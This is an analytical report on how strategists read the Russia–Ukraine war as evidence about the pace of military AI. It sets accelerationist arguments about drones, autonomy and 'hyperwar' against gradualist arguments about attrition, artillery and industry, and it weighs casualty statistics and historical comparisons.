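# How the Russia–Ukraine War Is Read as Evidence About the Pace of Military AI

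## The war and the two ways of reading it

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, eight years after it annexed Crimea and backed an armed revolt in the eastern region of Donbas. The war is the deadliest in Europe since 1945. It is also the first in which two large armies fight with millions of small drones and both regularly use artificial intelligence (AI), in software that finds vehicles in video, steers drones onto targets or sorts reports for commanders. Strategists, soldiers and AI researchers therefore study the war for signs of how quickly AI will change military power, and they reach opposite conclusions.

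Some see the war as a new kind of warfare that took about three years to arrive, and they expect AI to drive the next change at least as fast. Others see a slow war in which shells, factories and the supply of soldiers still matter most, while drones fill gaps. Both readings can appear in the same publication. A contributor to Small Wars Journal writes that the world is "currently undergoing a revolution of military affairs", meaning that new technology is making established doctrine fail and forcing armies to reorganise, as the musket once did. Another article in the journal describes drones as "a stopgap solution" that many smaller countries use to make up for a lack of money, soldiers or better weapons. Both writers are discussing drones, and much of the argument over AI in Ukraine is really about drones.

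### The course of the war

Russia first planned to take Kyiv quickly, but its armoured columns stalled on the roads north of the city and had withdrawn by early April 2022. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri, that Ukrainian troops had help from Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 armed drones and from ordinary camera drones by the Chinese maker DJI, which let a small unit spot a Russian column 8 to 10 kilometres away. Further Ukrainian counter-attacks that year recovered much more land. Bolton and Nagl (2026) estimate in *Innovation and Adaptation*, an article for the US Army War College, that Ukraine has retaken half of what Russia seized in 2022.

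The front hardened in the summer of 2023, when a large Ukrainian counteroffensive failed against deep, well-prepared Russian defences. Many of the attacking brigades were inexperienced, and they had too little mine-clearing equipment and air support. From that year on, the war was mostly one of attrition, in which each side tries to wear down the other's people and equipment faster than they can be replaced. For example, at Avdiivka, a town in Donetsk region that Russia took in early 2024, Russian commanders massed far larger forces and accepted far higher casualties, while the defenders tried to keep their units intact. Ukraine broke the pattern in August 2024 with a surprise crossing into Russia's Kursk region, but could not hold the ground.

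Over the same years, the drones changed in kind and in number. First-person-view (FPV) drones came into use as weapons in early 2023. These are small, cheap aircraft, usually carrying explosives, whose pilots see through the onboard camera. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, Molloy puts Ukraine's output at about 5,000 drones in 2022, from seven companies, and at 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, from more than 500. Defence analysts use the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. Armies once had to choose between accuracy and volume. Drones now cause most of the casualties at the front and have also emptied it. In November 2026 the Austrian newspaper Krone described a "kill zone" 10 to 30 kilometres wide, and up to 50 in places, where infantry can hardly move on foot or in vehicles without drawing an attack.

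Both sides also struck far behind the front line. Russia came to launch hundreds of drones and scores of missiles in a single night. Ukraine, which had few Western long-range missiles, built up a campaign of long-range drone strikes on Russian industry and supply and stepped it up again in 2026. The first attacks in which software chose the target also date from this period. A drone maker has described a one-off Ukrainian test with ten such aircraft in about 2024 (Tyson, 2026, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*). The Insider, citing the *New York Times*, reports that an experimental Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 (*Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026).

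At the start of December 2026 the front is almost still. Russia gained just under 20 square kilometres in November, after two months of small net losses, and holds about 19 per cent of Ukraine, according to an AFP count in Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*. The line runs through Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson regions and touches three others. In the north of Donetsk region, a Ukrainian offensive called Operation Vivaldi had won back 277 square kilometres by October, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*. On 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, claimed only "a certain stabilisation" and said he expected heavier strikes on civilian targets over the winter, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful armatei ucrainene, despre situația pe front*. Those strikes have begun, and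 the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) records three daytime strikes in a row in a growing campaign against Kyiv and other cities.

Peace talks continue without result. American mediators brought the two sides together in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, but the round ended with only a promise to continue and to invite the Europeans. On 29 November President Volodymyr Zelensky offered a ceasefire along the current front line, but Moscow still demands that Ukraine cede territory in Donbas. American, European and Ukrainian officials met online on 4 December to agree on a common position, but the next round has no date, Fenbert (2026) reported that day in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*.

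### An FPV attack from request to impact

Much of the dispute about AI concerns particular moments in a drone attack, so it helps to follow an attack from start to finish. The fullest plain account is *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), by a former Slovak officer who flew drones with a Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) team in Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025. His drones had four propellers, measured 7 to 12 inches along each side, carried up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive and cost about $500 a sortie.

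An attack starts with a request from a higher headquarters. Usually another weapon, such as a mortar, has already hit the target, and the drone is sent to finish it off. The crew first decides whether it can fly, since wind, rain, fog, darkness or jamming may rule it out. It then prepares a drone. About one in four has a fault that keeps it on the ground, most often in the radio receiver or the video transmitter. The crew then waits for a free radio channel, because as many as a dozen teams may share a handful of frequencies, and two drones on one channel will usually crash. The wait can last half an hour.

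Once the drone is in the air, the pilot, who may be 10 kilometres from the target, wears goggles that show only the video from its camera. The drone has no compass, satellite receiver or other navigation aid. The pilot relies on knowledge of the terrain and spoken directions from a navigator, who watches the same video along with images from whatever is tracking the target.

The hardest part of the flight is the end, when trees, buildings and hills cut off the radio signal as the drone drops towards the ground. A skilled pilot works around this by climbing, pointing the drone's nose at the target and letting momentum carry it in, which is accurate enough to hit a truck but often not a doorway. In about one sortie in ten, the drone hits the target but the charge fails to explode. When everything goes well, a sortie takes about 15 minutes from request to impact. In 43 per cent of the sorties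 that Jajcay's team flew, the drone hit the intended target and detonated.

Radio is the weak point throughout, and electronic warfare exploits it by jamming, spoofing or intercepting the radio and satellite signals that drones and weapons depend on. Sometimes the jamming comes from a drone's own side. Ukrainian infantry carry small portable jammers, and Jajcay describes soldiers who switched them on whenever they heard a drone, without waiting to learn whose it was.

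One remedy is to replace the drone's radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable that trails behind it. The cable carries commands and video, so a jammer has nothing to disrupt. It adds weight, makes the drone harder to fly and can snag, but a person still steers all the way to the target.

The other remedy is software called terminal guidance, or last-mile autonomy, which steers a drone through the last stretch of flight to a target that a person has chosen. In the version Krone explains, known as "pixel lock", the pilot marks an object in the camera picture, and the onboard computer fixes on those pixels and flies the drone into the object even if the link to the pilot fails. In the attack just described, this software would replace the climb and the blind dive, while the crew would still do everything before that.

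Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Most people now cite the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia as the example, because its software picked the target. Ukraine's forces follow the principle that a person must order each attack, although no law requires them to.

AI is also used outside the drones for decision support, in software that combines sensor data, finds or ranks targets and helps commanders choose, but does not itself fire. Ukraine's Delta system is the usual example. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how it scans drone and satellite footage for vehicles and troop movements, so that an officer reviews a set of likely targets instead of hours of raw video.

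An adaptation cycle is the time between a new weapon or tactic appearing at the front and the other side fielding a response. In spring 2022, Ukrainian units used camera drones to great effect. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers, and by autumn Ukrainian crews had added signal amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries that extended the drones' range to 10.5 kilometres. According to Molloy, both sides went through such cycles in weeks between 2024 and 2026.

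### Who the two camps are

The following chapters call the two sides accelerationists and gradualists, though few people use either word for themselves. Accelerationists expect AI to change military power within years. Gradualists expect the change to take decades, at a pace set by mass, industry, doctrine and slow adoption. In other debates about AI, "accelerationist" means someone who wants the technology to come faster. Here it refers only to what someone expects, so it includes some researchers on catastrophic AI risks who expect rapid change in warfare and fear it.

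Technology executives, drone makers and many Ukrainian officials tend towards the accelerationist side. Vadym Kushnikov, who runs the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, told Krone that drone development has reached a turning point and that the rule of keeping a person in the decision will not last much longer. Jajcay notes that enthusiasts, "especially in Silicon Valley", have claimed that drones might replace artillery. Gradualists are more common among scholars who study how armies absorb new weapons, and among officers who have had to supply and repair those weapons and train soldiers to use them. But profession is a poor guide to which side someone takes. Serving and retired officers have argued both cases, sometimes in the same journals, and Jajcay wrote his disillusioned article in answer to fellow officers who compare the FPV drone to the musket.

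### Three claims that run together

The camps don't divide neatly because "the war shows AI is changing warfare" can mean that drones have changed this war, that AI has changed this war, or that much more capable AI will change war quickly. Writers slide from one claim to another, and the way people in Ukraine use the terms makes that easy. Kostiuk and colleagues point out that people there call almost any machine with some basic automatic function "autonomous" and use "AI" for a range of software tools, some of which only follow a patch of contrast in a video picture.

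The claim about drones concerns cheap motors, batteries, cameras and radios, and the people who build and fly them. Hardly anyone denies it, though how deep the change goes is open to argument. The claim about AI requires evidence that software did something the hardware and pilots would not have done without it. The kind of FPV attack that Jajcay describes uses no AI.

The forecast about more capable AI is even further from the evidence of the war, because it concerns a different kind of system. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which run in large data centres and can write software, analyse documents and plan. A drone carries a small model that does one task on a small computer. The Insider shows a computer of roughly this kind, the Nvidia module that Russia fits to its Molniya drone. To reason from drones to frontier AI, a forecaster must make assumptions about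 how armies would bring general-purpose models into their work, and how fast armies that are not fighting for survival would adopt them.

A person can therefore consistently accept the first claim and doubt the last. Jajcay thinks the usual figure for the share of casualties that drones cause is "probably broadly accurate". He would still advise NATO armies against acquiring FPV drones as things stood in 2025, because the drones are unreliable, good pilots take months to train, and the drones would need a second supply chain alongside the artillery's. He does not discuss frontier AI, but a gradualist could raise the same three objections to almost any new system.

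It is just as coherent to hold the reverse, that AI has done little in Ukraine so far because the models on the drones are so small, but that general-purpose models will soon do a great deal. Kostiuk and colleagues come close to this view. They find that AI has mainly aided human operators, who keep control of lethal decisions, and that small teams of people and machines currently work better than autonomous swarms. But they also write that the future advantage belongs to whichever side first integrates AI on a mass scale, and they see Russia and China as well placed to do it.

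Bolton and Nagl fit neither label well. They count AI and the newest drones among the most useful technologies the war has produced, and they want the US Army to buy and experiment faster. They also stress the old lesson of mission command, which means telling junior leaders what to achieve and letting them decide how. By their account, Russian forces at Bakhmut also had AI tools and unmanned systems, but rigid central command kept them from using these as well as the Ukrainians did.

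## The case that the war shows fast, AI-driven change

When Eric Schmidt first visited wartime Ukraine, in September 2022, he found tanks, artillery and trenches. By the summer of 2025 he was writing that he had seen "the beginning of a new kind of warfare" and that the two armies were inching towards fully automated warfare. Those who make the accelerationist case start from the speed of that change, then argue that AI will continue the change that cheap drones began.

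Schmidt ran Google for ten years and later chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He had already made part of the argument with Mark Milley, formerly America's most senior military officer. In *America Isn’t Ready for the Wars of the Future*, Milley and Schmidt (2024) wrote that Ukrainian drones and their operators were using AI to avoid obstacles and identify possible targets.

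### Schmidt on systems, robots and jamming

Schmidt's fullest account of the war is *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (2025), which he wrote with Greg Grant of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They date the change to the summer of 2023, when the commander of a drone unit in Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade told them that FPV drones had begun to change the war. Until then, people judged a Ukrainian brigade mostly by its Western tanks, armoured carriers and guns. By 2025 people judged it by how many skilled drone operators it had and how many drones it could launch. The commander's unit had grown from 400 troops to more than 1,000. Russia still sent tanks forward occasionally, but it relied mainly on small groups on foot or on motorcycles, because a drone costing less than $800 could destroy a tank.

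None of this required AI, and the case for AI begins with the problems that remain. Pilots lose many drones through their own mistakes, jammers cut the radio link, and about 3,000 Ukrainian soldiers fly reconnaissance drones around the clock, a job that software could take over. Schmidt and Grant report that algorithms already help pilots find, follow and hit targets, and that engineers retrain the targeting models every night on new combat footage. They argue that software will decide the next phase of the war, after a first phase defined by hardware.

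Schmidt and Grant also describe weaknesses in the software that bear on this forecast. Crews keep adding armour and camouflage to their vehicles, which makes the vehicles hard for a trained model to recognise, and algorithms do badly at spotting scattered infantry, especially in woods. They also report that more than 75 per cent of Ukrainian drones were going after infantry in mid-2025, so the software did badly at the drones' most common task.

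Schmidt put the case more broadly in a 2026 interview, Noema's *AI & Drones*. He called the war "the largest revolution in military affairs in history". He said that armies should stop thinking in terms of platforms, meaning individual tanks, ships or aircraft, and focus on the whole system of sensors, networks, software and weapons with which they see, decide, strike and update themselves faster than their enemy. He expects AI to support every weapon in such a system. He also expects armies to reverse the order in which they enter a fight, sending robots in first to absorb fire and people last.

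Something close to this has apparently happened on a small scale. Kasapoğlu (2026) writes in *Ukraine's Drone War*, a report for the Washington think tank Hudson Institute, that Ukrainian units reportedly seized a Russian position in April 2026 using only aerial and ground drones.

Schmidt thinks jamming will lead every serious military to put AI on its drones. Sooner or later, he reasons, the enemy will cut the link between pilot and drone. A drone that depends on the link is then useless, while one with the right software can finish the attack alone. People would move from being "in the loop", where they authorise each shot, to being "on the loop", where they supervise many machines and step in when something looks wrong. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he wants people to keep controlling.

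He also warns about a danger of rivalry that he calls the "asymmetry of restraint". If one side requires a person to approve every shot and the other does not, the cautious side may come to believe that its own soldiers are dying because of its scruples. He compares this to poison gas in the First World War, which armies had promised not to use but adopted once an enemy had used it.

Both arguments are weaker than they first appear. Fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming, and Schmidt and Grant themselves wrote in 2025 that cable-guided drones had "taken hold of the frontline". Armies therefore have more than the two options Schmidt offers, although cable has drawbacks that create real pressure towards autonomy. As for gas, Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks in the Second World War and did not use them against one another in battle. Fear of retaliation can also keep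 armies from using a weapon.

Schmidt also sells the kind of drone that he says jamming will force armies to buy. The 2025 article discloses that he invests in companies supplying drones to Ukraine. He had earlier founded White Stork, a start-up for AI-guided attack drones, and called himself a "licensed arms dealer", according to Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says the Ukraine War turned him into an arms dealer* (2024). The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes his present company, Perennial Autonomy, as a key player in AI work at the Ukrainian front. The company's Hornet strike drone costs $10,000 to $11,000, locks onto a target from 300 to 500 metres away and can complete its dive after its control link fails, according to *Ексголова Google розкрив головну зброю майбутніх війн* from the Ukrainian news outlet Главком.

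That interest does not make him wrong, and his business and repeated visits give him a view of the front that few outsiders have. He also does not always flatter his Ukrainian customers. In September 2026 he warned that Russia, once "big, slow, and not very capable", was now catching up in innovation, as Fakti.bg's *Eric Schmidt* reported. But he closed with an appeal for more Western money and technology for Ukraine, which would also benefit a drone supplier.

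### Zagorodnyuk's test for a revolution

Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, bases his argument on an explicit test and relies much less on AI. His Carnegie Endowment paper, *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026), starts with the history of the term. Soviet theorists in the 1970s and 1980s expected networks of sensors and precise weapons to give whoever built them first an enormous advantage. American strategists took up the idea and added that armies would also need new concepts and organisation, and the 1991 Gulf War became the standard demonstration.

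He concludes from this history that technology alone never makes a revolution. His test is whether an army that keeps its old doctrine stops being competitive. Railways and the telegraph fail this test because they transformed supply and command in the nineteenth century but left the basic logic of battlefield doctrine mostly intact. He argues that several trends in Ukraine together amount to a revolution, although he accepts that people seldom recognise such shifts while they are happening.

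One trend is precise mass, whose range is growing. Zagorodnyuk points to "mid-strike" drones that fly 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front to hit depots, command posts and air defences. NATO uses crewed aircraft and expensive missiles for such strikes.

Control of the air now also differs by altitude. An army can keep enemy jets away and still have hundreds of small drones overhead, too low and too cheap for its fighters and missiles to deal with. Commanders can no longer expect that winning the air battle will let their troops move safely on the ground.

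Movement on the ground has also become very hard, because Ukraine's Delta system can cut the time between spotting a target and hitting it to minutes or even seconds. Troops who gather for an attack take losses before they meet the enemy, so Russia sends forward a handful of soldiers at a time. Earlier military revolutions mostly helped the attacker, but Zagorodnyuk writes that this one seems for now to help the defender.

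He also cites rapid adaptation, since units rebuild their own drones and share improvements with one another. But the trends in air control and movement matter most under his test, because established doctrine has stopped working in those areas. Cheap precision weapons alone might only have been an improvement on existing artillery shells.

Zagorodnyuk takes most seriously the objection that drone warfare is "poor man's airpower". According to this objection, Ukraine uses drones because it has few modern aircraft and too few soldiers, and a richer army would not need them. He grants that Ukraine turned to drones because of shortages, but replies that the resulting methods also work against well-supplied armies. Iran's cheap one-way drones hit American bases and Gulf infrastructure despite advanced defences. When nineteen Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO countries spent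 far more on stopping them than the drones had cost.

The reply rebuts the claim that drones matter only to poor armies, but it does less to show that a war between well-equipped armies would look like the one in Donbas. Iran and the Polish incident show that long-range drones are expensive to stop, but the deadlock on the ground might still loosen if one side had an air force able to destroy drone crews, depots and factories. Kasapoğlu, who largely shares Zagorodnyuk's view, concedes that Ukraine relies on drones because it is short of manpower, ammunition and older weapons, and that drones cannot yet fully replace artillery or airpower.

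Zagorodnyuk advises caution about some observers' claim that precise mass is already "intelligent." Fully autonomous weapons are immature and often disappoint in battle, and most of the intelligence in a drone attack still comes from the people who fly and modify the drones. He expects autonomy to compound the other changes once it matures, and he notes that spending on it far exceeds anything in earlier cycles of military innovation. But he argues that the other trends have reshaped the war even without full autonomy. An accelerationist can therefore cite him to show that the change is fast, but not that AI caused it.

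### From cheap drones to machine speed

The economics writer Noah Smith draws bolder conclusions about AI from drones. In *All non-drone militaries are obsolete* (Noahpinion, 2026), he argues mainly from cost. An FPV drone costs about $500, a 155-millimetre shell about $4,000 and a modern tank $5 million or more, so by his reasoning a defender runs out of money or ammunition first. Smith takes these prices from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company, The Fourth Law, makes autonomy software for drones.

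Azhnyuk applies the same arithmetic to lasers, which many people expect to clear drones from the sky. The maker of one laser told him that it needed about three seconds per drone and cost roughly $3 million. An attacker could buy 6,000 FPV drones for that money, and Azhnyuk doubts that the laser could stop even 600 arriving together. His comparison leaves out the cost of the crews needed to launch 600 drones at once, though software that let one person launch many drones would reduce that cost.

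Smith argues that batteries have become cheap enough for long flights and AI good enough to guide drones and often to choose their targets, so the only thing missing is AI that directs large numbers of drones together. "That's coming very soon," he writes. Schmidt also expects many cheap drones to communicate in real time and act as one, according to Charter97 (2026). Smith supports the prediction mainly with Azhnyuk's description of a drone that a soldier launches from a smartphone and that then finds, bombs and films its target by itself. This is useful evidence of what one company is building, but it does not establish what most crews at the front do.

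Kasapoğlu calls the emerging form of conflict "hyperwar", a term from a 2017 article for the US Naval Institute. It means using AI, sensors and autonomous machines to speed up the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to machine speed. He explains the change through a 1916 formula by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. In its simplest version, Russia's losses per day equal *u* × *U*, where *U* is the number of Ukrainian soldiers fighting and *u* is the number of Russian soldiers each one puts out of action per day. A matching formula gives Ukraine's losses.

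Lanchester treated *u*, the effectiveness of each unit, as fixed. Kasapoğlu objects that a drone's value in Ukraine varies with the operator's skill, the jamming, the software, the terrain and the enemy's latest countermeasure. In these terms, the accelerationist hope is that a software update could raise *u* across a whole army without adding a soldier, but enemy countermeasures can lower it just as quickly.

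He does not estimate how much AI has raised it so far. In his own survey of the front in 2026, he finds AI mostly in limited roles, such as assisted navigation, target recognition and terminal guidance, while a person still flies or supervises the drone. One exception is Russia's V2U, which appears to pick targets with an onboard computer. He mainly concludes that cheap, replaceable weapons "under human command" are here to stay, which is a more modest claim than the word "hyperwar" suggests.

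### Who counts the casualties

Accelerationists most often cite the share of Russian casualties that drones cause. In 2025, Schmidt and Grant put it at 80 per cent and said drones also accounted for 90 per cent of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles. Zagorodnyuk writes that Ukraine's drone units make up 20 per cent of its personnel and inflict over 80 per cent of enemy casualties. None of the three explains who did the counting. Kasapoğlu cites estimates for 2025 that drones caused 70 to 80 per cent of the dead and wounded in both armies.

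In 2026 Schmidt and Smith both moved to a higher figure, 96 per cent, which comes from Ukraine's government. According to *Over 35,000 confirmed russian losses*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, drones killed or seriously wounded 33,988 Russian soldiers in March 2026 and artillery 1,363. Drones therefore account for 96 per cent of the total. This breakdown has no separate category for mines, rifles or aircraft bombs, although President Zelensky attributed the 1,363 to artillery "and other attacks", according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones caused 96% of Russia’s losses in March* (2026).

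The ministry takes its numbers from ePoints, a system that awards Ukrainian units points for each hit they can prove on video. Units can exchange the points for drones and communications equipment, which gives them a reason to claim as many hits as they can. The video requirement makes it hard to invent a hit, but someone must still judge from the footage whether a soldier is seriously wounded or only lying still.

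The cameras cause a larger distortion. An FPV drone films its own attack, while a shell, a mine or a rifle does not, so the system records casualties caused by drones far more completely than those caused by other weapons. Kabachynskyi (2026), in *Russia hits grim high in March 2026, losing 35,351 troops*, acknowledges that nobody can identify the exact result of every artillery strike or fully verify the casualties of a firefight. If, for illustration, cameras caught only one in five of the casualties caused by other weapons, the real number of those casualties would be about 6,800 instead of 1,363, and the drones' share would fall to 83 per cent. Casualties are also hard to attribute to one weapon, because drones often finish off soldiers or vehicles that a mortar has already hit, as Jajcay's team usually did.

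Ukraine's two official counts also differ. Razomua's *March could be the bloodiest month for the Russian army in 2026* (2026) reports that the General Staff's tally rose by about 29,000 killed and seriously wounded in the first 28 days of March. At that rate the full month would come to a little over 32,000. The video count was about 3,000 higher than that, though it should miss some casualties. Either one of the tallies is wrong or the two use different definitions of a serious wound. Razomua also notes that the General Staff's highest month was January 2025, with 49,100, so March 2026 was a record only in the bonus programme's count.

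Together, the figures make it very likely that drones cause most casualties, though estimates of 70 to 80 per cent are safer to rely on than the figure of 96 per cent. None of the figures separates drones that used AI from drones that a pilot steered all the way.

### Drones per day, Spiderweb and the Black Sea

Smith also writes that Ukraine went from using "just a few thousand" FPV drones a day to around 60,000 within a year. He gives no source or method, and the starting point looks too low, since Molloy's figure of 4.5 million FPV drones built in 2025 averages more than 12,000 a day. The figure of 60,000 is high but possible. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 151,207 targets hit in March 2026, and Schmidt and Grant estimate that an average unit succeeds with at most one FPV drone in ten. If FPV drones had made all those hits, with one drone in ten succeeding, Ukraine would have used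 about 49,000 a day. The true number was probably lower because other weapons made some of the hits. Use has clearly grown several-fold, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, is the camp's best example of reach. Ukrainian agents smuggled small drones into Russia and launched them from truck beds at airbases deep inside the country. Schmidt and Grant argue it shows that a country can now strike far beyond the front without controlling the air. They put the bases 5,000 miles from Kyiv, presumably a slip for kilometres, since no part of Russia is that far away. They do not say how many aircraft the drones destroyed, and they do not credit AI with the result, which depended as much on smugglers and truck drivers as on the drones.

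The naval campaign in the Black Sea had larger effects. By March 2022 Russia had nearly eliminated Ukraine's navy and could blockade the ports around Odesa, which handled most Ukrainian grain exports. Ukraine responded with small uncrewed boats that a workshop could build, each carrying a camera, a satellite link and an explosive charge in the bow. According to Kasapoğlu, the first publicly reported attack damaged at least two Russian ships in Sevastopol on 29 October 2022. Three weeks later, boats struck Novorossiysk, 420 nautical miles from Odesa. In July 2023 two larger boats, each carrying nearly a tonne of explosive, hit the Kerch Bridge between Russia and Crimea.

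Schmidt said in the Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025) that drones had "managed to destroy the Russian Navy" in the Black Sea. Kasapoğlu reports that Ukraine had destroyed or damaged roughly 30 per cent of Russian naval forces in the area by 2026, using missiles and aerial drones as well as drone boats. The strategic result was still remarkable, because Russian warships went on the defensive and could no longer blockade Ukrainian trade as before.

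People steered these boats throughout, over satellite links such as Starlink. Kasapoğlu sees this as an advantage because operators could respond to the unexpected and Ukraine could start fighting without waiting for a fully autonomous boat. The campaign is therefore strong evidence that cheap uncrewed weapons can change a war within about a year but, if anything, evidence against the claim that AI drove the change.

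### The step from drones to AI

Set out in order, the accelerationist argument looks like this:

1. Between 2022 and 2026, cheap drones went from scouting aids to the weapon that causes most casualties.
2. They made established doctrine fail, because armies can no longer mass near the front and control of the upper air no longer protects troops below.
3. Jamming, the danger to pilots and the sheer number of drones reward whichever side gives more of the work to software.
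4. Armies that refuse to do so will fall behind, so their rivals' choices will force them to follow.
5. Therefore AI will change military power within years, as drones did.

The evidence for what drones have done is good, even if the casualty figures are discounted. Armies also have a real incentive to automate, though fibre-optic cable and satellite links remove some of it. But the argument also assumes, usually without saying so, that software will be able to do the work soon after armies want it to.

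Drones met that condition from the start. According to an American Enterprise Institute (AEI) chapter written around the beginning of 2025, the war has introduced no wholly new weapons. Small quadcopters were already on sale in large numbers before 2022, and soldiers had only to arm them and learn to use them. Software that can tell friend from enemy was not ready in the same way. Both armies drive T-72 tanks and other Soviet vehicles, often close together, so recognising a tank as a T-72 does not show which side it belongs to.

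AEI's chapter also gives the best historical reason to expect rapid change, which is that long, large wars change fighting far faster than peacetime does. The technologies of trench warfare were mostly ready before 1914, and the First World War brought them to full development within about 18 months. Armies took roughly another 18 months to find ways out of the trenches. If that pattern holds, the pressure to beat jamming should produce autonomous weapons quickly. The chapter predicts large numbers of them within 12 to 18 months "at the outside".

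That deadline passed around the middle of 2026. In April, Zagorodnyuk still called fully autonomous weapons immature, and according to Kasapoğlu's report, which covers strikes in June, people still flew or supervised most drones. The forecast was too early, at least for autonomous weapons in large numbers. If the change came a year or two late, accelerationists would still be closer to the truth than anyone who expects it to take decades.

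## The case that attrition, mass and industry still decide

Most gradualists start from "Back in the Trenches", an essay that Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, published in the journal Foreign Affairs in August 2023, while Ukraine's counteroffensive was failing. Biddle was answering strategists such as T. X. Hammes, who saw "a genuine military revolution" in Ukraine's drones, AI and quick use of commercial technology, as Hungarian Conservative's *How the Lessons of the War in Ukraine Are Reshaping Future Battlefields* recounts. He summarized the essay for Military Times in one claim: "the tools in Ukraine are sometimes new, the results they produce are mostly not."

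He tested that claim by counting losses. He reasoned that if sensors, drones and precision weapons had transformed war, armies should be losing people and equipment at far higher rates than in earlier wars.

### Biddle's comparison with the world wars

He began with tank losses. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half. Germany's losses equalled 113 per cent of its January tank stock in 1943 and 122 per cent in 1944. Losses could exceed 100 per cent because factories kept sending new tanks to the front, where many were also lost. The Soviet figures for those years were 109 and 80 per cent. At Amiens in 1918, Britain lost 98 per cent of its tanks in four days, yet few people concluded that the tank was obsolete.

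The pattern was similar for aircraft. By the original essay's count, part of which Vandenbroeck reprints, Ukraine had lost more than a third of its air fleet and Russia about 4 per cent. The German air force lost 251 per cent in 1943.

Biddle estimated that Ukrainian artillery caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three casualties in the Second World War and two in the First. He took the Ukrainian defence ministry's figure for Russian casualties, assumed that artillery had caused 85 per cent of them, and divided by the number of rounds Ukraine had fired. He read the result as a steady rise of roughly 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year since 1914, with no sudden jump when drones began to find targets for the guns.

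Biddle's explanation is that armies adapt. Russia learned to jam the satellite signals that guide the HIMARS rockets America sent in 2022, which made them much less accurate. But he puts more weight on changes in behaviour. When soldiers spread out, dig in and hide, a weapon that would devastate troops in the open kills far fewer of them. SIWPS, his institute at Columbia, says that differences in how armies use technology often affect the outcome more than changes in the technology itself.

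The first year of the war gave Biddle something close to an experiment, because both armies had roughly the same kinds of weapons throughout 2022, yet some offensives took large areas and others failed. His *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, written after the 2023 counteroffensive failed, attributes the difference to the defenders. An attacker can break through if the defending troops are badly supplied, unwilling to fight, or strung out in shallow positions close to the front. Russian forces around Kyiv, Kharkiv and Kherson fitted that description in 2022. On this account, the counteroffensive failed because by late spring 2023 Russia had built deep, prepared defences of a kind that has frustrated attackers for more than a century.

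Some of Biddle's figures support his argument better than others. The tank comparison is stronger than he presented it, because he compared eighteen months of losses in Ukraine with single years of the Second World War. But a loss rate also depends on how often an army puts its tanks at risk. A tank hidden ten kilometres behind the front survives but does very little. A low loss rate can therefore mean either that tanks are still useful or that commanders no longer dare to use them.

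Eight casualties per hundred artillery rounds is nearly three times the Second World War figure, so Biddle's phrase for the increase, "not by much", understates it. His trend also rests on only three data points, with almost eighty years between the last two. Those points fit a slow climb from three to eight, but they also fit decades of little change followed by a jump in 2022, which is what his opponents believe happened.

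Long before the war in Ukraine, Biddle warned against announcing military revolutions too early. In 2004, according to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, he listed six inventions whose effects on war people had overestimated at the time: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. The list is a good warning about timing, but it is weaker evidence that enthusiasts are wrong in the long run, since aeroplanes and atom bombs did go on to change war a great deal.

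### Drones as substitutes

*Evolution Not Revolution*, published in February 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where Schmidt's co-author Grant works, reaches a conclusion close to Biddle's. It covers the war up to August 2023 and draws on published sources and interviews with officials. People still flew nearly all the drones by hand. Crews sometimes worked together through shared software or ordinary messaging apps, but the drones did not coordinate with one another. Neither side kept an advantage for long, because both could buy the same commercial parts. Ukraine pioneered the FPV attack drone, but by the summer of 2023 Russia was using its own against Ukraine's counteroffensive.

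CNAS judged that "mass artillery fires still dominate battlefield outcomes" and that drones mattered most as spotters for the guns. Typically, an FPV drone disabled a vehicle and artillery then destroyed it. By the time Jajcay was flying in 2024 and 2025, that order had often reversed, with a mortar hitting first and a drone then destroying the target. Other points still hold, including that small drones carry small charges and that copying is quick. Later in 2024, CNAS (2024) added that Russia had scaled up drone production in a way Ukraine could not match, and concluded that clever innovation was necessary but not sufficient.

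The 2024 study also said that its verdict would change if drones became more autonomous and more widely connected to other weapons. Two and a half years later, Mandle (2026) made almost the same reservation in the US Army War College's online journal, arguing that drones had not reshaped strategic outcomes but that full autonomy might. Both see the effect of drones in this war as gradual, and neither rules out faster change from AI.

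Nick Carter, who headed Britain's armed forces from 2018 to 2021, argues in *A New Way of Warfare Requires More Than New Tech* (2026) that Ukraine uses drones "mainly as substitutions for missing capabilities", above all artillery and large numbers of infantry, and that they "have produced stalemate rather than decisive maneuver". He grants that drones have become the biggest killer on the battlefield. But they cannot take and hold ground, or shock a defender as a tank attack can, and no army has yet used them in a new kind of offensive that breaks the deadlock.

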